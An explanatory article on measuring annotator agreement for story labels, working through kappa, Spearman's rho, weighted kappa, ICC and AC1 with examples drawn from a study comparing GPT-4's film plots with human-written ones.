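# Human annotation of stories: rank correlation, kappa and what agreement values mean

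## Judging stories: the labels and the two statistics

Annotators read texts and label them according to written instructions. Researchers who study stories use annotators to record narrative features, such as the shape of a story's plot or the point where it reaches its climax. Comparisons of human and machine storytelling rely heavily on these labels. For example, someone has to mark where each story peaks before researchers can show that machine-written stories peak too early. Since people read differently, researchers usually also report how well their annotators agreed. Two common measures are Cohen's kappa and Spearman's rank correlation (rho).

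### Three questions about one story

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares film plots written by people with plots written by the language model GPT-4. Its guidelines for annotators include a 39-sentence synopsis of *Jaws*. In the film, a shark kills a swimmer off a New England beach town. The mayor wants the beaches open, and the shark kills a boy. Police chief Brody, the oceanographer Hooper and the shark hunter Quint go after it in Quint's boat, but the engine fails and the shark eats Quint. Brody shoves a scuba tank into its mouth and shoots the tank.

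A researcher could ask a reader which plot shape a story has. Tian and colleagues offer seven story arcs, expanded from a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, and each describes the course of the protagonist's fortune. They label *Jaws* "Man in a Hole", in which things start well, a crisis comes, and the hero finds a way out. Other arcs include "Icarus" (a rise, then a sharp fall) and "Riches to Rags" (a gradual fall). The arc is a categorical label, one of several named classes with no order among them.

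The researcher could also ask how suspenseful the story is, from 1 to 5, which gives an ordinal label. A 4 is more than a 3, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as big as the step from 4 to 5. The wording of the question matters a good deal. Annotators in *Spoiler Alert* (2026) rated from 1 to 5 how well a story retains narrative tension across its arc, with tension defined as the distance between what the reader knows now and the answers the story has yet to reveal. The instructions in *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) ask instead for the suspense the reader personally feels at that point, whatever the writer was aiming for. Someone who has seen *Jaws* ten times may feel very little suspense and still judge that the story holds its tension well.

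Finally, the researcher could ask at which sentence the climax falls. The guidelines put it at sentence 37, where Brody fires. The researcher can record only whether the reader chose sentence 37, or can also measure how far off they were, so that sentence 38 is a near miss and sentence 12 is a bad one.

### Subjective, but not arbitrary

None of these questions has an answer that anyone can look up. Tian and colleagues describe how careful readers can assign different arcs to the same story, because one dismisses an obstacle as moderate and another counts it as a real fall. This could easily happen with *Jaws*. About a quarter of the way through the synopsis, local fishermen catch a tiger shark and the mayor declares the beaches safe. A reader who counts that as a real recovery finds two falls and two rises, which makes the story a "Double Man in a Hole".

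Still, the text rules out a lot. It would be very hard to defend "Riches to Rags" for a story that ends with the shark dead and Brody paddling home. The climax question gives a rough idea of how much the text constrains people. When Tian and colleagues tested human readers against their reference labels, the readers hit the exact climax sentence 50.4% of the time and landed within three sentences of it 82.4% of the time. The synopses averaged about 38 sentences, so a blind guess would hit the exact sentence less than 3% of the time and the seven-sentence window around it about 18% of the time. (A guesser who knew that climaxes come late would beat those figures, so the comparison flatters the readers somewhat.)

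How much annotators can disagree depends on the question and the rules that come with it. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, say that annotators will inevitably disagree on highly subjective tasks. In their running example, which is much less subjective, annotators rate how specific a student's study goal is from 0 to 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while a goal that names the Friday tutorial and the five articles to read for it scores 2. Four annotators with PhD-level expertise reached an agreement score above 0.85 on this task, where the evidence is explicit in the text. Stories contain far fewer explicit cues for rating suspense.

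Disagreement can also be systematic. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven annotators marked whether online comments counted as stories. Their agreement was middling, 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. But some annotators were consistently stricter than others across the whole dataset, so much of the disagreement came from different thresholds for what counts as a story rather than from carelessness.

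Researchers have several people label the same text because a single reader's label reflects both the story and that reader's habits, and one person's labels aren't enough to separate the two. If several people follow the same instructions and arrive at the same labels, the habits of any one of them probably didn't matter much. This only works if they label independently, so *Spoiler Alert* asked its annotators not to consult each other or look at each other's files.

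### Same label: observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa

The simplest way to compare two annotators is by observed agreement, the share of items they labeled the same way. If they match on 70 of 100 stories, observed agreement is 0.70.

Two people who never read the stories would still match on some labels by chance. If they picked at random, they would match on average on half of the items with two labels, a third with three labels, and a seventh, or about 0.14, with the seven story arcs. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. In their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) discuss a case where 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Annotators who assigned labels at those rates without looking would match on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse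 than chance.

Chance agreement is the agreement to expect if the annotators labelled independently of each other, each at their own base rates. Cohen's kappa puts the two quantities together. With po for observed agreement and pe for chance agreement:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved. The bottom is the most they could have achieved.

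Artstein and Poesio work an example with 100 utterances from dialogues, and the same counts serve for stories. Suppose two readers sort 100 synopses into those that end well and those that end badly:

| | A: ends well | A: ends badly | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: ends well | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| B: ends badly | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total for A | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They match on 50 + 20 = 70 stories, so po = 0.70. For chance agreement, use the totals. Reader A says "ends well" 70% of the time and reader B 60% of the time, so if neither paid any attention to the stories, both would say "ends well" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of them. Both would say "ends badly" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Adding these gives pe = 0.54, and

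kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.35

Here, 70 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.35, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means the readers agreed every time, 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agreed less often than that.

Chance agreement is a modelling assumption, since real annotators don't label stories at random. The result depends on which assumption is used, and on this same table, a coefficient that treats both labels as equally likely is 0.40. Several relatives of kappa change part of the calculation, including weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale), Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1. Cohen's kappa compares only two people. Researchers with three annotators either average kappa over the pairs or use a version for larger groups,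 such as Fleiss' kappa. Artstein and Poesio consider the second option better practice.

### Same order: Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between two annotators' lists of ranks. Each annotator's answers are ranked from lowest to highest, starting at 1. Rho is 1 if both annotators produced the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

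In this example, two readers mark the position of the climax in five synopses. Reader A's answers are labels published by Tian and colleagues. Reader B is invented, but each of B's choices is plausible. In *Jaws*, B chooses the explosion that kills the shark rather than the shot that causes it, and in *The Dark Knight*, B chooses the death of Harvey Dent rather than the moment when Batman subdues the Joker.

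| Synopsis | A's sentence | B's sentence | A's rank | B's rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jaws* | 37 | 38 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| *Fair Play* | 30 | 22 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| *The Dark and the Wicked* | 28 | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| *The Dark Knight* | 24 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4's counterpart to *Fair Play* | 20 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When no annotator has tied answers, there is a shortcut. Square the difference between the two ranks for each item, add up the squares, and with n items

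rho = 1 − (6 × sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared rank differences add up to 6 and n is 5, so rho = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. If B had completely reversed A's order, they would have added up to 40 and rho would have been −1. Tied items each get the average of the ranks they occupy. The shortcut no longer holds when there are ties, so researchers use the ordinary correlation of the ranks instead. Rating hundreds of stories from 1 to 5 will produce many ties.

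In the two sentence columns, the readers never chose the same sentence for any of the five stories, yet rho is 0.70. If B had always picked the sentence right after A's, rho would have been 1, still without a single match. For this reason, James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, treats correlations as indicators of association "rather than reliability in the strict sense".

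Kappa measures how often two people gave the same label, corrected for chance, and rho measures how similarly they ordered the items. Rho can't be used for story arcs, because the arc labels have no order. It is a natural candidate for sentence positions, because plain kappa would treat a disagreement of one sentence and a disagreement of twenty as equally bad.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when other annotators repeat it. Validity is whether it captures the property the researcher wants to measure. Suppose the instructions told annotators to find the climax by counting the sentences and marking the one three quarters of the way through the story. Annotators who counted correctly would all agree, so kappa and rho would both be 1, but the labels would contain no information about the plot.

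Real guidelines contain milder versions of this. Tian and colleagues tell annotators to choose the earliest sentence when an event runs over several and any of them could be the turning point. The rule is sensible, and it would probably have moved reader B's choice in *Jaws* from sentence 38 to 37. But any gain in agreement comes from a convention about which sentence to write down, not from a better understanding of what a climax is.

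Artstein and Poesio argue that researchers need reliable labels before they can show that a scheme is valid, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme doesn't suit the material. But agreement doesn't prove that a scheme is valid, since annotators may share the same prejudice. Low agreement can also come from real ambiguity in the text, as James points out, and this applies especially to fiction. In that case the labels may be fine, and the story supports more than one reading.

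### How many readers, and how many numbers

Labelling stories is slow and costs money, and the panels of annotators are small. In *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters in machine-written stories, two annotators label each story and a third chooses the final label when they disagree. The annotators first needed training in the relevant literary theory, and the test set contains 100 stories. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people read each story. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) had three crowd workers score each of its 1,056 stories on six criteria and averaged their scores. In one task in *Spoiler Alert*, two of three annotators labelled each item.

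These studies usually have two or three annotators per text, even though Artstein and Poesio write that researchers seldom consider two enough outside small-scale work. Some panels are larger. *ARGUS* had seven annotators, *Steering Readerly Dynamics* had ten people rate each story, and *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (2026) had five readers pick the most salient sentence of each short story, then ranked the sentences by how many readers had picked them.

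Researchers typically summarize a panel's consistency with one or two numbers for each kind of label. Tian and colleagues had three annotators read each synopsis and reported one Spearman correlation for the turning points and one Cohen's kappa for the story arcs.

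## An expert annotation study of story arcs and turning points

Tian and colleagues studied how GPT-4's stories differ from people's, and much of their answer depends on labels that trained readers gave to film plots. They describe most of the steps from recruiting the readers to publishing the findings, so the study is useful to follow from start to finish.

### The film plots

The human-written plots are Wikipedia's synopses of recent English-language films. GPT-4 had probably seen summaries of famous films during training, so Tian and colleagues removed those films, using the length of a film's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of fame. That left 819 synopses.

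They then had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each synopsis. GPT-4 first replaced every name, place and other unique detail in the synopsis's first one to three sentences and altered the title. It then wrote a full synopsis from the new title, the new opening and the film's genre. This made 1,638 plots, with the human and machine versions roughly the same length.

The two versions can differ greatly, as they do for the horror film *The Dark and the Wicked*. In the film, a brother and sister return to the family farm in Texas, where their father is dying. Their mother hangs herself, a demon tricks the brother into cutting his own throat, and at the end the demon takes the sister. In GPT-4's version, the siblings return to a ranch in California, find an old diary and learn that their family is cursed because their ancestors stole land from Native Americans. They make amends, their father's breathing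 steadies, and the locals treat them as heroes.

Pairing the plots like this is sensible, because if one set had contained more horror films, a difference in endings might only have reflected genre. But screenwriters invented the films and Wikipedia's editors condensed them to about 700 words, whereas GPT-4 made up the plot and the summary in one step. Some of the differences between the sets could therefore be differences between condensing a story and inventing one.

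Annotators labeled 440 of the 1,638 plots, which averaged 705.6 words. Tian and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 440.

### The readers

Each of the 16 annotators had a bachelor's degree in English, was studying for one, or had experience analyzing stories. They went through several training sessions and a qualification task before they started.

Three of the annotators read each plot, for a total of 1,320 readings. If the group shared the work evenly, each person read about 80 plots, or roughly 58,000 words. Each reading produced one arc and normally five sentence positions.

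### Instructions for the arcs

Vonnegut drew the hero's fortune as a line on a graph, and in 2016 Reagan and colleagues tested his idea on 1,327 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They split each book into segments and computed how happy or sad each one was, according to *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018). The arcs therefore came from computed scores, not from readers' labels. They found six shapes, which *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes as sequences of rises and falls. Tian and colleagues use these six and add "Double Man in a Hole".

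| Arc | Course of the hero's fortune | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Rags to Riches | rise | Cinderella |
| Riches to Rags | fall | Oedipus |
| Man in a Hole | fall, rise | Double Man in a Hole, Cinderella |
| Double Man in a Hole | fall, rise, fall, rise | Man in a Hole, Cinderella |
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise | Rags to Riches, Man in a Hole, Double Man in a Hole |
| Icarus | rise, fall | none listed |
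| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | Riches to Rags |

Tian and colleagues gave annotators short questions to help them choose an arc from this list: does the protagonist have a humble start, do they make a significant gain, and how many rises and falls are there? The answers nearly determine the arc. A humble start followed by a gain and no falls is "Rags to Riches". If the hero also loses everything halfway through and then recovers, it's "Cinderella". *Jaws* has one crisis and one way out but no humble start, so it's "Man in a Hole". The guidelines include worked examples like this one, and annotators could also record a second choice of arc.

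These questions should make the labels more consistent, but annotators still had to decide what counts as a fall. The last column of the table shows the pairs of arcs for which that is hardest, which Tian and colleagues call "hard pairs". In each pair, one arc turns into the other if a reader dismisses a single rise or fall as too small to count. For example, "Cinderella" without the dip in the middle is "Rags to Riches".

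*Towards a science of human stories* (2017) places even Cinderella, the story that gave the "Cinderella" arc its name, in the "Rags to Riches" group. The label appears in a note beside a reprint of Vonnegut's description of the story, which clearly rises, falls and rises again: the fairy godmother's presents lift Cinderella step by step, she drops back into rags at midnight, and the prince then makes her happy forever.

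The list of hard pairs seems to come from the researchers' judgment. They don't publish a count of which arcs their annotators mixed up. The list also has no partner for "Icarus", which seems odd because a reader who ignores that arc's opening rise would be left with "Riches to Rags".

### Instructions for the turning points

The five turning points come from a screenwriting scheme by the story consultant Michael Hague, which divides a film into six stages. Each turning point is an event that separates one stage from the next. Papalampidi, Keller and Lapata (2019) used the scheme in *Movie Plot Analysis via Turning Point Identification*. They wanted to train a model to find the turning points, so they had people mark them in Wikipedia synopses of 99 films.

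Tian and colleagues reworded the definitions slightly and used *Jaws* as an example. The table compares the *Jaws* labels with the average positions Papalampidi and colleagues measured in the 84 films they trained their model on.

| Turning point | What the annotator looks for | Sentence in *Jaws* (of 39) | Average position in 84 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | the introductory event that sets the stage | 2 (5% of the way through) | 11% |
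| Change of plans | the main goal takes shape or changes | 6 (15%) | 32% |
| Point of no return | the protagonists commit to their goal | 19 (49%) | 51% |
| Major setback | the protagonists face a serious challenge or failure | 31 (79%) | 74% |
| Climax | the peak of the story, where the central conflict resolves | 37 (95%) | 89% |

Annotators had to pick one sentence for each event, choosing the earliest if several fit. The events had to follow the order in the table, except that the point of no return and the major setback could swap places.

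Papalampidi and colleagues had assumed that every film contains all five turning points and required their annotators to choose exactly one sentence for each. Tian and colleagues let annotators who were unsure leave out the change of plans, the point of no return or the major setback, or mark more than one sentence for it, although the researchers discouraged this.

The definition of the major setback also became looser. Papalampidi and colleagues define it as the event "where everything falls apart", while Tian and colleagues ask for a critical juncture with "significant challenges or failures", which allows much milder events. In GPT-4's version of *The Dark and the Wicked*, the sentence labeled as the setback describes the hauntings escalating as the father's health declines, which fits the looser definition but hardly the stricter one.

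Careful readers can follow all these rules and still disagree. In the original film's synopsis, the climax label is on sentence 28, where the demon tricks the brother into seeing his wife and daughters dead in the kitchen. The demon takes the sister in sentence 32, and a reader who thinks of her as the main character could reasonably put the climax there.

### How well the readers agreed

Tian and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.90 for the turning points and a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 for the arcs. They write that these values "indicate a substantial agreement" and take this as a sign of the annotation's quality.

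The test in which readers found the exact climax sentence about half the time covered all five turning points, and Tian and colleagues also ran several language models on it. The last column of the table shows the average distance between the choices of the two annotators in Papalampidi and colleagues' study, as a share of the synopsis length.

| Turning point | Same sentence (Tian) | Within three sentences (Tian) | Average distance (Papalampidi) |
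|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 59.6% | 88.2% | 3.3% |
| Change of plans | 40.3% | 72.3% | 5.0% |
| Point of no return | 37.0% | 68.9% | 10.6% |
| Major setback | 45.4% | 77.3% | 1.1% |
| Climax | 50.4% | 82.4% | 1.5% |

On average, the readers picked the exact sentence 46.6% of the time. They did best on the opportunity and worst on the point of no return, where almost a third of the answers were more than three sentences off. This makes sense, because it is often hard to say when a character has fully committed to something. *Fair Play* is a thriller about two hedge fund analysts whose secret engagement sours after the woman gets the promotion the man expected. Its labelled point of no return is a sentence in which she goes to a strip club with her colleagues instead of celebrating with her fiancé, but several other sentences could have been chosen.

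Tian and colleagues don't report how many comparisons these rates are based on. All ten percentages fit 119 comparisons per turning point, apart from one rounding difference. If 119 is right, each exact-match rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The difference between the rates for the opportunity and the point of no return would then be real, but the difference between the change of plans and the point of no return could easily be noise.

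The models, all from 2024 or earlier, did worse on exact matches, averaging between 18.8% and 31.3%. With three sentences of leeway, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro slightly beat the human readers on the opportunity (89.2%) and the climax (83.0%) but trailed them on the three events in between.

Papalampidi and colleagues measured how often two annotators chose the same sentence and how far apart their choices were as a share of the synopsis. They reported neither rho nor kappa. They developed the scheme on 30 films, trained two new annotators with the resulting instructions, and had both label the same five films. The two chose the same sentence for 16 of 25 turning points (64%). Their choices were 4.3% of the synopsis apart on average, or about one and a half sentences. One annotator then labeled each of the remaining films alone.

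In both studies, readers had the most trouble with the change of plans and the point of no return. The overall exact-match rates were 64% and 46.6%, but 25 labels from five films leave a margin of almost 20 points either way, too wide to call the difference real.

Papalampidi and colleagues also tested a baseline that ignores the text and always picks the sentence at the usual position for each turning point. Its choice matched the reference label 28% of the time and was on average 7.3% of the synopsis's length away from it. So a good part of any agreement on turning points comes from annotators knowing roughly where in a story such events belong.

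Agreement also depends on how finely annotators divide the text. For some of the films, Papalampidi and colleagues gave annotators the labeled synopsis sentences and had them find the matching scenes in the full screenplay. Although the annotators knew which event to look for, the scenes they chose overlapped by only 35.5%. Their choices were about two scenes apart on average, so they were usually looking at the same part of the script.

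### What the labels showed

Tian and colleagues found that the first three turning points come at similar places in human and GPT-4 plots, while the major setback and the climax come earlier in GPT-4's. They show this in a graph of the distributions but don't give average positions. In *The Dark and the Wicked*, for example, the major setback comes 78% of the way through the film's synopsis and 55% of the way through GPT-4's, and the climax comes at 88% and 71%. GPT-4's synopsis then continues for nine more sentences, in which the ranch recovers and the sun sets.

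The arcs differ even more. "Man in a Hole" is the most common arc in both groups, with 30.7% of the human plots and 51.3% of GPT-4's. "Rags to Riches" makes up 4.4% of the human plots and 13.0% of GPT-4's. Plots that end badly are much rarer among GPT-4's. "Riches to Rags" makes up 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's, and "Oedipus" makes up 9.3% and 1.7%. "Icarus" is rare in both groups, at 4.9% and 2.9%.

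These percentages are consistent with 205 human plots and 238 GPT-4 plots, a total of 443, which is close to the 440 that Tian and colleagues report. On those counts, 30 human plots and 3 GPT-4 plots are labeled "Riches to Rags". The three unhappy arcs together account for 59 of the 205 human plots and 14 of the 238 GPT-4 plots.

A gap that wide could remain even if annotators disagreed often, depending on the kind of disagreement. None of the hard pairs combines a happy ending with an unhappy one, so readers who mostly confused arcs within those pairs would still have agreed on how the stories end. The finer comparisons are less certain. "Double Man in a Hole" makes up 21.0% of the human plots and 12.6% of GPT-4's, a difference that depends on whether readers counted a second setback as a fall.

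Most of the evidence for the claim that GPT-4's stories lack suspense doesn't come from the annotators. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 name the main character of each plot and suggest three adjectives for that character's emotions in every sentence. They then looked up the adjectives in a dictionary that rates words for emotional intensity and for how positive they are. Human plots scored as more intense and less positive than GPT-4's, especially in the second half. The agreement values of 0.90 and 0.62 don't apply to these scores, and GPT-4 was in effect judging the emotions in its own stories.

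Tian and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's happy endings may come from its training on human feedback, which pushes models toward positive, helpful answers. To test whether it could write other endings, they asked it for stories with specific arcs. It produced the requested arc 54% of the time on average, ranging from 71% for "Man in a Hole" to 33% for both "Cinderella" and "Riches to Rags". These results only partly support their conclusion that the model struggles with negative plots, because it produced "Icarus" and "Oedipus", which both end badly, 67% and 64% of the time. It seems that GPT-4 could often write an unhappy ending on request but rarely did so unprompted. Some of the misses may also reflect the difficulty of labeling arcs rather than a failure to write them.

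They also tested turning points as a writing aid. Annotators ranked three versions of a story: one that GPT-4 wrote from a plain outline, one from an outline in which it had marked the later turning points, and one that used the setback and climax of a human-written plot. The plain version came first for suspense only 7.9% of the time, against 48.3% with GPT-4's own turning points and 46.1% with the human ones. So the categories are useful for writing stories as well as describing them, although this result reflects readers' preferences and doesn't measure how accurately anyone located a turning point.

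### What the paper leaves out

Tian and colleagues give the two agreement values in a single sentence, which is no more detailed in the published proceedings than in the preprint. They presented the study at a computational linguistics conference in November 2024.

The paper doesn't explain how the rho of 0.90 was calculated. The researchers could have pooled all five turning points from all the stories, calculated a separate rho for each turning point and averaged the five, or calculated one within each story. These methods can give very different results, particularly because the rules already fix most of the order of the events. The paper also doesn't mention what they did when an annotator left out a turning point or marked two sentences for it.

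The 0.62 has a similar problem. Each story had three annotators, drawn from a group of 16, and Tian and colleagues don't say whether they averaged Cohen's kappa over pairs or used a version for larger groups and called it Cohen's. It is also unclear whether a second choice of arc counted toward agreement, and how they combined the three answers into the one label each story has in their results.

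They also don't give separate values for human and GPT-4 stories. A single figure for both groups would overstate agreement on the human stories if annotators found GPT-4's plots easier to label, and understate it if they found them harder. The main findings compare these two groups, so the separate values are probably the most important numbers missing.

Finally, they don't state whether the annotators knew which plots came from GPT-4. For the later experiments, they shuffled the stories and hid the prompting method, and the annotators they interviewed learned that the stories were AI-generated only after finishing their work. They describe no such precautions for the arcs and turning points.

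Hiding the source might not have helped much, because most annotators could probably tell human plots from GPT-4's after a few dozen. The human plots read like Wikipedia. GPT-4's version of *The Dark and the Wicked* opens with siblings whose lives "put a vibrant appeal to the audience", and near the end it includes the line "the movie concludes with a panoramic view of the ranch".

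## Why rank correlation and kappa disagree about the same labels

Two readers rate the suspense of the same stories from 1 to 5. Spearman's rho for their ratings is 1.00, but Cohen's kappa is −0.23. Both values can be correct, because several features of a set of labels affect the two statistics differently. The small examples below use invented readers, and the larger ones come from published studies.

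### One reader rates higher than the other

Suppose reader A gives four stories the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4, and reader B gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both readers put the stories in the same order, so rho is 1.00. But they never give a story the same rating, so observed agreement is 0. Chance agreement is a little higher than that. Each reader uses four ratings a quarter of the time each, and the two readers have the ratings 2, 3 and 4 in common, so they would match by chance on 3 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.1875 of the stories. That gives

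kappa = (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875) ≈ −0.23

Shifts like this are common with rating scales. Kroll and Kraus (2024), in *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems*, expect every rater to have a different baseline for what a 4 is, particularly if nobody has calibrated the raters on shared examples. The strict and lenient annotators in *ARGUS* have the same problem with yes-or-no labels.

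Whether a shift matters depends on what the researcher does with the ratings. If both readers rate every story, a constant shift raises the average for human stories and the average for machine stories equally, so the difference between them stays the same. If the lenient reader rated most of the human stories, the shift distorts that difference. A shift can also change how many stories score 4 or higher. Rho would be 1.00 in all of these cases.

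Kappa also doesn't measure the size of a shift well. If A rates two stories 1 and 2, and B rates them 4 and 5, the readers are three points apart and share no ratings. Observed and chance agreement are both 0, so kappa is 0, which is higher than the −0.23 for readers who were only one point apart.

### Near misses on an ordered scale

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements the same, whatever their size. In the next example, readers B and C each match reader A on six of ten stories. On the other four, B always differs from A by one point, while C differs by two points on two stories and by four points on the other two.

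| Story | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Raw agreement is 0.60 for readers A and B and also for readers A and C. Every reader uses each rating twice, so chance agreement is 0.20 for both pairs. Both therefore have a kappa of (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.50, but rho is 0.90 for A and B and 0.00 for A and C.

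Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version of the coefficient that gives partial credit. The researcher chooses a penalty for each size of disagreement, and then

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty expected by chance is the average penalty when each of one reader's ratings is paired with each of the other's. Ordinary kappa gives every mismatch a penalty of 1. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two ratings, and with quadratic weights it is the distance squared, so a four-point difference gets 16 times the penalty of a one-point difference.

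| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.90 | 0.00 |

For quadratic kappa, the average squared difference is 0.4 between A and B and 4 between A and C. By chance, it would be 4 for either pair. So C's ratings are no closer to A's than a random shuffle would be, even though A and C match on most of the stories.

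Weighted kappa also gives a more sensible value for the readers who were one point apart. Their average squared difference is 1, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 ≈ 0.71. The same eight ratings therefore give −0.23 with unweighted kappa, 0.33 with linear weights, 0.71 with quadratic weights and 1.00 with rank correlation.

The weights in a weighted kappa are a judgment call. It isn't obvious that a two-point disagreement about suspense is twice as bad as a one-point disagreement, or four times as bad, and a reader needs to know which weights the researcher used to interpret the result.

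*BANTMEDQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) used quadratic weights for this kind of data. Two doctors used a five-step scale, from completely incorrect to completely correct, to rate language models' answers to medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted on Facebook. The doctors gave the same rating to 62.5% of the answers and were within one step on 93.8%. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.76. If both doctors had used all five steps equally often, ordinary kappa would have been (0.625 − 0.20) / 0.80 ≈ 0.53.

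### The intraclass correlation

In the last table, quadratic-weighted kappa and rho were identical because the readers had the same average rating and the same spread. Quadratic-weighted kappa belongs to a family of statistics that includes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from noise or differences between raters.

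The link is easiest to see in the formulas for two readers. Here cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and var is the variance, which measures how spread out one reader's ratings are:

Pearson correlation = cov / √(var_A × var_B)

ICC for consistency = 2 × cov / (var_A + var_B)

quadratic-weighted kappa = 2 × cov / (var_A + var_B + (mean_A − mean_B)²)

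Quadratic-weighted kappa differs from the consistency ICC only in adding the squared gap between the readers' average scores to the denominator. In the example where one reader scored every story one point higher than the other, the covariance and both variances are 1.25. The Pearson correlation and the consistency ICC are both 1.00, but the extra 1 in the denominator lowers quadratic-weighted kappa to 2.5/3.5 ≈ 0.71.

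The ICC and the Pearson correlation differ when one reader uses more of the scale. Suppose A rates three stories 2, 3 and 4, while B rates them 1, 3 and 5. Rho and the Pearson correlation are both 1.00, but the ICC and quadratic-weighted kappa are 0.80. Ordinary kappa is only 0.25, because the readers give the same rating to only one of the three stories. When the readers' ratings are positively correlated, quadratic-weighted kappa is at most this ICC, and the ICC is at most the Pearson correlation. Rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and on rating scales with few extreme values it is usually close to the Pearson correlation of the ratings.

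*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments. Two experts with PhDs in tax law then rated 28 of the extracted issues from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including generality (being neither too narrow nor too broad). On generality, the first expert's ratings averaged 4.75 and the second's 4.32. The Pearson correlation was 0.63, but quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.48 and linear-weighted kappa 0.40. At least part of the drop from 0.63 to 0.48 comes from the 0.43-point gap between the two averages.

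There are several kinds of ICC (James lists six), so a paper that reports "the ICC" without naming the variant is ambiguous. Two of the variants use the same ratings but differ in whether a shift between raters counts as disagreement. For the readers who were one point apart, the ICC for consistency is 1.00 and the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77. The absolute version approaches the 0.71 of quadratic-weighted kappa if the same pattern repeats over hundreds of stories. Other variants describe the average of several raters instead of a single rater. If the ICC for one rater is 0.50, the ICC for the average of three such raters is 0.75. The second figure is right for a study that averages its ratings, but a poor guide to how well any two readers would agree.

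### When nearly every story gets the same label

Weights don't help with labels that have no order, and kappa has a different problem there. If two readers judge whether each of 100 stories has a happy ending and agree on 90, their kappa still depends heavily on how common happy endings are.

| | Balanced stories | Skewed stories |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 90 |
| Both say no | 45 | 0 |
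| Only A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the skewed set, each reader says yes 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5%. The readers agree 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095 ≈ −0.05.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern of high agreement and low kappa in 1990, and it is now known as the kappa paradox. Whether it is a paradox is debatable. The two readers in the skewed set each found five stories without a happy ending, but they had none in common. If the study was meant to find those stories, the readers failed completely, and a kappa near zero is a fair description.

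Kappa can drop even when the readers are as accurate as before. Suppose each reader labels 95% of the stories correctly, whatever the ending, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on 90.5% of the stories, however many have happy endings, because they agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.95) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05). The last column gives AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| Stories with a happy ending | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
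|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The readers' skill is the same in every row, but kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.14. This makes it hard to compare kappas between sets of stories with different mixes of labels.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet developed the agreement coefficient AC1 because kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost every item. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) starts with an example of 125 people in which two raters agree on 94.4% of the cases, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet attributes the low value to the estimate of chance agreement. Kappa's estimate treats every label as if it could have been random, whereas Gwet assumes that raters know the answer for most items and guess on the rest.

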